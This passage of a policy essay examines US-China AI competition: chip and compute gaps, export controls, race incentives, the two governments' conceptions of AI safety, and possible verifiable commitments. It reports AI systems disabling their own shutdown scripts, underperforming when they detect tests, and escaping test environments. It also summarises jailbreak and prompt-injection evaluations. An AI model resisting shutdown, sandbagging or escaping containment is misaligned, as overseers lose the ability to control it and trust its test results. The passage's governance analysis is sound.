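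China's chip supply will probably keep it behind for years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million, each roughly seven times as powerful. That gives Nvidia about 25 times the total compute, and they expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Smuggling wouldn't change this much. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would produce in 2028 only about 11% of Nvidia's. (China also uses other chips, including Nvidia's, so the gap between the countries is smaller than the one between the two companies.)

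Electricity is China's main advantage, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help narrow the gap with the United States. But China still has less data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of all kinds in the United States and just over 24 in China.

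China can be only three months behind with so much less compute because a single training run uses a small part of a country's chips, and developers can copy published methods and distil rivals' models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but argued that total compute would matter more, because it determines how widely a country can use AI. The American compute advantage has lasted, and Raschka's figures suggest that the prediction about models was premature.

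### What the United States restricts

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It still bans sales of its most advanced chips there, though Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the less advanced H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The equipment restrictions may matter more in the long run, because Chinese factories can't buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to build its own before 2030.

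Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting computing power abroad. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed, for example, supplies them with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because buyers might pass the chips on.

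The rule took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as one of several threats to the fragile détente. The two presidents still met three days later, so tightening the controls did not stop the talks this time. Members of Congress want to go further, and the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

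### Why a lead can help or hinder an agreement

A country that is well ahead can spend time on tests without losing first place. A rival that breaks an agreement still has to catch up.

A three-month lead doesn't leave much time to wait, however. If American developers slowed to half speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would lose half a day of its lead every day, and a 93-day lead would last about six months. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but some of it does, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026). *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* distinguishes China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources. If half of China's pace came from such sources and slowed along with American developers, the same lead would last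 about a year. The real share is unknown, and it matters more to a decision about slowing down than the current gap does.

A country that is behind may worry that an agreement would keep it behind. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had none, refused and tested its first in 1949. China's government could see a cap on compute at today's levels in a similar way.

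The two measures of the gap therefore give each side a reason to be nervous. American officials who compare models see China close behind, and Roussel and colleagues found that the pressure to race is greatest when two states are nearly level. If Chinese officials compare chips instead, they see the United States pulling away, with American export controls helping to keep it ahead.

### What leaders say they believe

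Trump describes AI as a contest with one winner, telling reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, he acknowledged that AI has harmful elements that need careful management but opposed global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

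Treasury Secretary Bessent puts more emphasis on defence. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this makes losing about as bad as a catastrophe, which in the worked example greatly widens the range over which the prisoner's dilemma holds.

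Yet within two weeks of that remark, Bessent was promoting the incident channel and asking for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (quoted in Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The positions are consistent if he wants safety measures that don't reduce the US lead. The dialogue he outlined in November fits this reading because it included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

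Chinese officials usually present development and security as a pair. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, calls for equal emphasis on both and opposes using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries, a clear reference to chip controls. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of a responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good". Unlike Trump, he has called for shared international rules. But rules that restrained everyone would constrain the leading country most, so his support for them is weak evidence of what China would give up.

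### Investors, companies and the public

American developers also face commercial pressure from China. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn American laboratories their money, at a fraction of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the resulting fear that AI models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the laboratories' profit margins. A laboratory facing this competition loses customers if it slows down, and its investors expect growth.

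Even so, some executives want less speed. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both announced slowdowns at their own companies, according to the ABC News story on the summit. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. (The industry's proposals for pacing development come up later.)

Most Americans would apparently accept a slower pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. So a president who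 agreed to a mutual limit probably wouldn't face widespread public opposition, although people may answer differently when opponents call a particular deal a surrender.

Chinese opinion is harder to compare. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The question was about products, not the pace of development, and Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country's population. Xi doesn't face voters, so public enthusiasm may affect Chinese policy less than it would American policy.

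### The case for staying ahead instead of agreeing

A lead protects the United States whether or not China keeps its word, while an agreement protects it only as far as compliance can be checked. If Huawei stays four years behind Nvidia, a limit could give up an advantage that the United States would otherwise keep. A country with a comfortable lead can also stop at a dangerous point, do the safety work and continue without anyone else's consent. And if the first very powerful systems bring lasting power over other countries, people who value democracy have good reason to want a democracy to build them.

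This case is serious, but it depends on the leader using its lead to be more cautious. Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails. And although the lead belongs to the country, competing companies decide when to stop a training run. The first company to pause could lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up.

A lead also does not protect the United States from a Chinese accident. It could even make one more likely, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is weak may take risks it would otherwise avoid. And if AI does bring lasting power, China has just as strong a reason to prevent an American victory, and might use sabotage to do so.

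The compute advantage also strengthens the case for seeking a deal, because a government with far more chips than its rival can offer substantial restraint and still be ahead if the deal collapses. The United States could fall back on its lead if talks failed, so having that lead is a poor reason to avoid them.

### Ways to lower the pressure

The worked example can show roughly how some remedies change the incentives. The numbers are still fictional, and L is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning.

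| Change to the example | Prisoner's dilemma if L is below | Holding back is always best if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| The winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| A careful side beats a lone racer 30% of the time, not 10% | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Every chance of catastrophe halves | 5.2 | 14.3 |

Sharing benefits makes losing the race less bad and winning it less tempting. In the example, giving up a quarter of the prize shrinks the range of conditions in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma by more than half. But a winner can keep everything once the race is over, so sharing would have to start early, for example with access to models or to AI-designed medicines. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Most countries have stayed in the treaty,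 but many also had American or Soviet protection, so it is hard to say how much the promise helped keep them in.

Safety measures that take away less of a careful developer's chance of winning have the same effect in the table. A government can also fund research on such measures without waiting for a treaty. But if research makes racing itself safer, as in the last row, governments have less reason to avoid it. At L = 4, halving the odds of catastrophe turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The governments would still be better off than in the original race (a payoff of 0.05 each instead of −0.40), but they might miss an agreement worth 0.41. The research that helps diplomacy most is therefore the kind that lets developers be careful without falling far behind, such as work on fast, reliable tests before release.

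A limit that leaves the ranking unchanged is meant to address deadlock. The previous section described a leader that expected a 70% chance of winning a mutual race and feared that restraint would reduce this to 50%. If a limit kept its chance at 70%, the leader would prefer the limit to a race whatever the value of L. But the other side would have to accept a 30% chance of winning. If it thinks that more electricity and better chips would give it an even chance in a race, it will prefer to race whenever L is below about 0.6.

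The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, and Japan 315,000. It stopped a costly building race for more than a decade, though navies shifted some of their competition to cruisers. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement that set similar ratios between states might last longer if it included a schedule for revising them.

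Small reciprocal steps reduce what a government loses if its rival cheats, and they let each side build a track record before the stakes rise, though they barely change the prize or the danger. In September 1991 US President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Neither move relied on a treaty or inspections. However, neither side valued those weapons highly any more, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. The US-China incident channel is also a small reciprocal step, but it requires little sacrifice, so even a government that intended to race would have agreed to it. A step that required more sacrifice, such as sharing a test that exposes weaknesses in one's own models, would reveal more about a government's intentions.

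Shared information about danger can reduce the pressure to race by changing governments' estimates of L and the odds of an accident. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists both modelled how smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and Gorbachev later said that this knowledge had been a great stimulus to disarmament. That is a politician's recollection, and many other factors also pushed him toward disarmament. For AI, officials from rival states could test the same model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, conducted without Chinese officials. A joint test has to persuade both governments, because a frightened government facing an unworried rival may still end up racing. Test scores can also add to the pressure by showing who is ahead.

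### Whether to trade chip controls for safety commitments

Easing chip controls is one of the few things the United States could offer that China badly wants. The two countries have bargained over export controls before. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. Supporters of a bargain can argue that if the United States will trade export controls for minerals, it should be willing to trade some for safety. Easing the controls might also make Beijing less suspicious that safety talks are a way of holding China back.

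Opponents reply that the controls keep the lead from disappearing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls were always mainly about advanced AI, and that chips are just the means. If so, selling China chips in return for a promise to limit advanced AI would give China the means to break that promise, and it could keep the chips after doing so.

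The objection is strong against large sales of chips, but weaker against concessions that Washington can reverse. Washington could promise not to tighten the controls further for a year, or let Chinese developers rent a limited amount of compute in third countries, which the operator could cut off at any time. The November rule makes renting harder, but it also requires end users to be identified, which such an arrangement would need. Beijing may not want to depend on computers that Washington can switch off, and the AI items in the September lists include no exchange of this kind. Still, the United States would risk much less by allowing a small amount of rented compute in return for a commitment it can check than by allowing the sale of millions of chips in return for a commitment it can't check.

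## Whether different political systems can agree on what safety means

A government can check a commitment only if it knows what would break it, and the United States and China don't use "safety" for the same things. This is partly because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing attacks). An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean a model that obeys its operators, or a chatbot that doesn't criticise the Communist Party.

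### What official texts put under safety

China's most detailed list is a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. It took effect in November 2025 and names 31 types of risk:

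| Group | Types of risk | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or loss of privacy | 7 | 20 |
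| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. At least 500 more questions cover what the model must refuse to answer. Another 500 cover what it must not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than refuse them all.

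None of the 31 types deals specifically with helping someone build a biological weapon, or with a system that escapes its operators' control. Chinese regulators cover dangers of that kind in a separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. The framework describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

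The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second edition might preview later technical standards and possibly regulations. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the third edition a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to.

The nearest American equivalent to the Chinese list is a voluntary guide to generative AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. Its twelve risks overlap with the Chinese ones on privacy, bias, obscenity and intellectual property. Unlike the Chinese list, it counts access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk, and it omits subversion and harm to the national image.

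The Trump administration has since given more weight to national security. In 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a Geneva security-policy centre, notes that the scheme focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), another order on 29 September gave regulators 60 days to define "Super Intelligence". American officials had already put the term in the name of the dialogue with China.

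The European Union's approach to safety starts with protecting individuals. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it bans social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It doesn't apply to military or national-security uses. The EU's code of practice lists four risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

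Many developing countries are more concerned with whether they will have the technology at all. GCSP reports that India and much of the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. In an interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), AI Safety Connect co-founder Nicolas Miailhe says some African governments that are still building power grids and internet connections fear that AI will make them dependent on foreign suppliers. These governments could see a rule that restricts access to strong models more as exclusion than as a safety measure.

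### An evaluation that mixed two kinds of safety

In autumn 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In jailbreaking tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

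CAISI also counted four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The agency's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists security shortcomings and censorship together as possible risks to users and to US national security.

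Chinese regulators could accept the security tests as they stand, since TC260 also lists malicious instructions and bypassed safeguards among the risks of AI models. They couldn't accept the political test, because the Chinese standard may require an answer that CAISI marks as a failure. A joint evaluation would have to omit this test, which is feasible, since the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyber capabilities.

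The United States also has political requirements, but they are much narrower. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, whereas the Chinese standard covers services offered to the public.

### Shared, disputed and opposed concerns

The concerns in the texts fall into three groups. A concern is shared if both governments want to prevent the same event, and disputed if both see a danger but would set different limits. It is opposed if one government sees something as protection and the other sees the same thing as the threat.

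| Concern | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Shared | A mistaken launch could destroy both countries |
| Help with biological weapons | Shared | A contagious pathogen would spread to both |
| Attacks by criminals and terrorists | Shared | Neither government gains from arming them |
| Loss of control | Shared, least securely | Both would lose, but they differ on how likely it is |
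| Harmful content | Disputed | Both object to fakes and fraud, but not to the same speech |
| Surveillance | Disputed | All use it, under very different legal limits |
| Open release of model weights | Disputed | It helps defenders and attackers alike |
| Chatbots' answers on Chinese politics | Opposed | Each government's correct answer can be the other's failure |
| Chip export controls | Opposed | Washington counts them as protection, Beijing as a danger |

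The evidence of agreement is strongest on nuclear command, where Biden and Xi stated in 2024 that humans should stay in control. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) call this the most significant advance from that period's talks. The United States and China also already belong to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons.

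In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. The chair's statement at a Shanghai AI conference in July called for cooperation against the same kinds of group. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers preventing attacks by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. But the American and Chinese governments disagree about which groups are terrorists. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, and China objected. A rule that names acts, such as attacking a water system, instead of groups avoids this disagreement.

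Loss of control belongs in the shared group, with some reservations. Chinese official texts are more explicit about it than American ones. In September, Trump compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). An American negotiator may therefore find it easier to discuss AI agents that break into computers than human extinction, even when the same test would detect both dangers.

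GCSP also includes mass persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes", which seems too optimistic. Every government dislikes manipulation by its enemies, but governments may disagree about what counts as manipulation. A Chinese official might include a foreign chatbot's account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and an American official might include a chatbot's denial that they happened.

China and the United States are not clearly divided over open release. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the Trump administration has also encouraged American developers to publish weights. TC260 criticises both open and closed release. Outsiders can't audit a closed model's safeguards. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy.

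Two events from 2026 illustrate the dispute. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Hugging Face investigated with an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after more restricted American models proved less useful. A month later, another open Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the barriers of a British government testing environment. A total ban on open release would have denied Hugging Face the use of GLM-5.2, but if there were no limits on release, nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

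### Evidence of convergence

Warnings about loss of control in Chinese texts have become stronger since 2024. The first edition of the framework said that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second, in 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of this scenario. The third describes AI as already showing a tendency to improve itself at an accelerating rate. In July 2026, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes the passage in its compilation *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

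On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the warning eleven days later. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

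However, the essay doesn't call for slower development, and its Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long text that is mostly about unequal access, slow negotiations and foreign export controls. The essay recommends less sensitive subjects for early cooperation, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It is therefore good evidence that a Chinese official may now talk about extinction, but weaker evidence that Beijing wants to begin negotiations with that subject.

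Scientists have gone further than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
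- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious harm on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Another statement, issued in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that countries could verify. The signatories can't commit their governments, but the statements show that experts from both countries can agree on specific wording. TC260 now describes several of the same behaviours, including deceiving evaluators and taking resources without permission.

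The June order is the main evidence on the American side. It addresses cyberattacks, which also concern China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Bessent has made a similar complaint about Chinese models. The two governments share a concern to some extent, since each wants protection from the other's AI, but neither has offered to restrict its own.

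### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges who disagree about morality and politics can still decide cases together. They reach what he called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they settle on an outcome, and perhaps a modest principle, but leave the deeper reasons open. For example, two judges may agree that a tenant can stay in a flat, one because contracts deserve respect and the other because poor people need housing.

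Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They proposed that researchers worried about present harms such as bias cooperate with those worried about more distant ones such as loss of control, on policies that both groups supported for their own reasons. Extending this to rival states is a bigger step, because states can deceive each other and have armies.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a precedent for agreement between states without a shared theory. When the United Nations drafted it, Catholics, liberals and Confucians supported many of the same rights for different reasons. In 1948, 48 countries voted for it and none against, but the Soviet Union and its allies abstained, along with Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Some governments found particular rights unacceptable even though they didn't have to agree on the theory behind them. The declaration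 also had no tests or penalties, so it was easier to accept than a limit on AI would be.

Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, a commentary in China Daily, suggest technical safety standards as a starting point for countries with different politics. Such a standard can leave the reasons out, but its authors still have to decide what to measure. Four steps help to show whether they can:

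1. Name the harm as an event that someone could observe.
2. Drop the justification from the text.
3. State a rule with a test that both sides would score in the same way.
4. Ask whether each government would apply the rule to its own developers and agencies.

### A shared example: help with biological weapons

States first need to specify the harm they want to prevent, and "misuse of biology" is too vague. A better description is that a model gives someone with little training enough help to produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The United States might justify a rule against this by pointing to terrorism, China to public safety and national security, and the European Union to the right to life, but the agreement doesn't need to include any of these justifications.

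The rule could require developers to try each new model on a sealed set of, say, 200 laboratory problems before release, using common jailbreaks. If the model gave working help with more than an agreed number, the developer couldn't release it. That number would have to be close to zero. The 90% pass rate in China's content standard may be tolerable for defamation, but it would be useless here, since one good answer could be enough. (The governments would also have to keep the problems secret, which makes joint testing harder.)

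The dispute over open release returns at the fourth step. A closed American model could pass a test because it refuses to help, even though it still has the dangerous knowledge. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a similar model, users could remove the refusals within days. An effective rule would test open models with their refusals removed, and Chinese developers would then face the harder test more often. Beijing might call that discriminatory. Washington could answer that the same test applies to any American company that publishes weights, but Beijing would probably want something in return.

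Government laboratories raise a similar problem. Scientists who develop vaccines may need a model that answers every question, and neither country would want to open its biodefence work to the other. The two sides could exempt such laboratories on equal terms. The rule would then apply only to companies, but it would still cover the models most people can obtain.

### A disputed example: fake recordings of leaders

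Harmful content as a whole fails at the third step. The Chinese standard prohibits "false and harmful information", and CAISI counts "inaccurate and misleading" answers, but neither government would let the other decide what is true. A narrower harm, the faking of political leaders' voices, does better. Qiushi reported that criminals did this across borders in several places in 2026. During a crisis, a fake order or declaration in a president's voice could deceive the other side's officials.

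China and the United States could support the same rule on AI-generated voice and video for different reasons, China for social stability and the United States to prevent fraud and military misunderstandings. The rule could require any company offering realistic voice or video generation to attach a hidden mark that software in both countries can read. Xiao proposes making such marking systems compatible. An inspector could test a service by generating 1,000 clips of well-known leaders and counting how many still carried a readable mark after ordinary compression, without having to judge whether any clip was true, offensive or funny. A mark would also restrict American political satire less than a ban would.

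The hard part is again getting governments to apply the rules to themselves. In 2023 the research firm Graphika found AI-generated news presenters in videos from a pro-China influence campaign, and Trump has posted AI-generated videos mocking political opponents. Intelligence agencies on both sides would also want to be able to make unmarked fakes. A rule that bound companies but exempted spies would reduce ordinary fraud but do little to reassure an officer who received a suspicious recording during a crisis. To provide that reassurance, the two governments would need a separate promise not to fake each other's leaders, and they would have trouble checking whether it was kept.

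The procedure lets the two governments agree on part of a disputed item. Where they oppose each other, as on export controls, neutral wording can't remove the conflict, but they can still bargain.

### Objections

Sceptics can point out that governments may mean different things by the same words. The American and Chinese governments both say that humans should control AI, but "human control" could mean that an engineer can shut a system down, or that the state can direct the company that owns it. An agreement that leaves the phrase undefined might fail the first time it is applied. Miailhe notes that there is still no common classification of AI risks, and that countries need to agree on how to recognise an incident. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have therefore included work on terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of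 Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

A test removes much of the ambiguity. If inspectors tell a system to stop 100 times during different tasks and it carries on three times, both sides can record three failures, whatever they think control is for. But a system that stops when told to, having already started copies of itself elsewhere, would also pass this test, and the parties would have to consider what they originally meant by control. If they made the agreement for different reasons, they have less shared intent to consult than parties to an ordinary treaty, so the agreement needs a way to settle new cases.

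Cooperation on safety could strengthen censorship. The methods that teach a model to refuse questions about pathogens can also teach it to refuse questions about Tiananmen. If foreign governments endorsed Chinese "AI safety" as a whole, Beijing could present its political controls as an international norm, and other authoritarian governments could copy them.

The technical part of this worry is probably small, because Chinese developers already have to meet detailed content requirements and know how. The danger of lending legitimacy is more serious. A treaty can reduce it by listing the harms it covers and stating that it endorses no other controls on content. Democratic governments can also decline to exchange tools for classifying political speech. These precautions don't eliminate the danger, because a government can misrepresent a treaty to its own public however it is worded.

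Officials may also not mean what they say. On 26 September Trump said of AI that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Eight weeks later, after meeting Xi, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Qiushi essay may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Xiao acknowledges that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the AI talks.

Shared definitions don't depend on sincerity, because a government can agree on what counts as a failed shutdown and still plan to cheat. The rules a government imposes on its own developers are better evidence of how much it cares than its speeches are. Neither China nor the United States has gone far in regulating the dangers they share. China's standard sets question counts and pass rates for political content, while its framework for loss of control is only guidance, though guidelines from May 2026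 do tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The United States asks for early access to frontier models but lets companies decline. If Beijing added biological weapons and loss of control to its standard with the same precision, or Washington made testing before release compulsory, the other government would have much firmer evidence of what its counterpart was prepared to do.

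## Turning shared concerns into specific commitments

A shared concern becomes a commitment once both governments can describe, in advance, an event that would break it. Suppose Washington and Beijing both fear that AI agents will break into power grids. They could turn that fear into at least five different promises:

- Incident notification: each government warns the other soon after learning that an AI system from its territory has entered a grid operator's network in the other country.
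- Testing before release: developers put every new model through an agreed set of hacking tests.
- Capability threshold: if a model passes more than an agreed share of those tests, its developer can't publish the weights.
- Compute threshold: developers declare every training run above a certain size.
- Prohibited use: neither government uses AI agents against the other's grid.

(A threshold is a measured level at which a duty begins.)

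### Comparing the five forms

| | What it measures | Who can measure it | How closely it tracks the danger | How soon it goes out of date | What secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Events that have already happened | The developer first, then its government | Closely, but only after the event | Slowly | Weaknesses in the model and in the systems it entered |
| Testing before release | Whether the developer ran the tests | The developer, or a tester with access to the model | Only as well as the tests do | Within months, as models master the tests | Test questions and details of unreleased models |
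| Capability threshold | A model's score on dangerous tasks | The same people | Closely, if the testers are skilled | The limit slowly, the tests quickly | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Compute threshold | Arithmetic done in training | The developer and the data centre, with rough estimates by outsiders | Loosely | Within a year or two | The size and use of data centres |
| Prohibited use | What armies and agencies do with AI | Mostly the agency itself | Directly | Slowly | Military plans and procedures |

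The prohibition covers the act that people fear, but few outsiders could tell if an agency broke it. Outsiders can estimate compute more easily, though it is a much weaker indicator of the danger.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, this gives 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model rivalled leading American chatbots of the time with a third of the compute in the EU's threshold.

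A fixed limit also becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.3 × 10^25, and a limit of 10^26 would not cover it. Training compute also does not reflect what a developer gains by distilling a rival's model or by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

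A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but a test score shows only the minimum a model can do. If one tester fails to get a model to break into a network, a more skilled tester may still succeed. A government that wants its own developers' models to test below the threshold has little reason to look for a more skilled tester.

The two kinds of threshold probably work best together. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, but they can't test the model until it exists. So a compute threshold could determine who has to run the tests, and the results could determine what they may release. The compute threshold would have to start low and keep changing, or dangerous models trained with little compute would go untested.

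### Which technical work rivals can share

American and Chinese experts would have to work together to agree on tests and definitions, and that is risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of joint work on four risks. The work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could also reveal other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or let a malicious partner do damage, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

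| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
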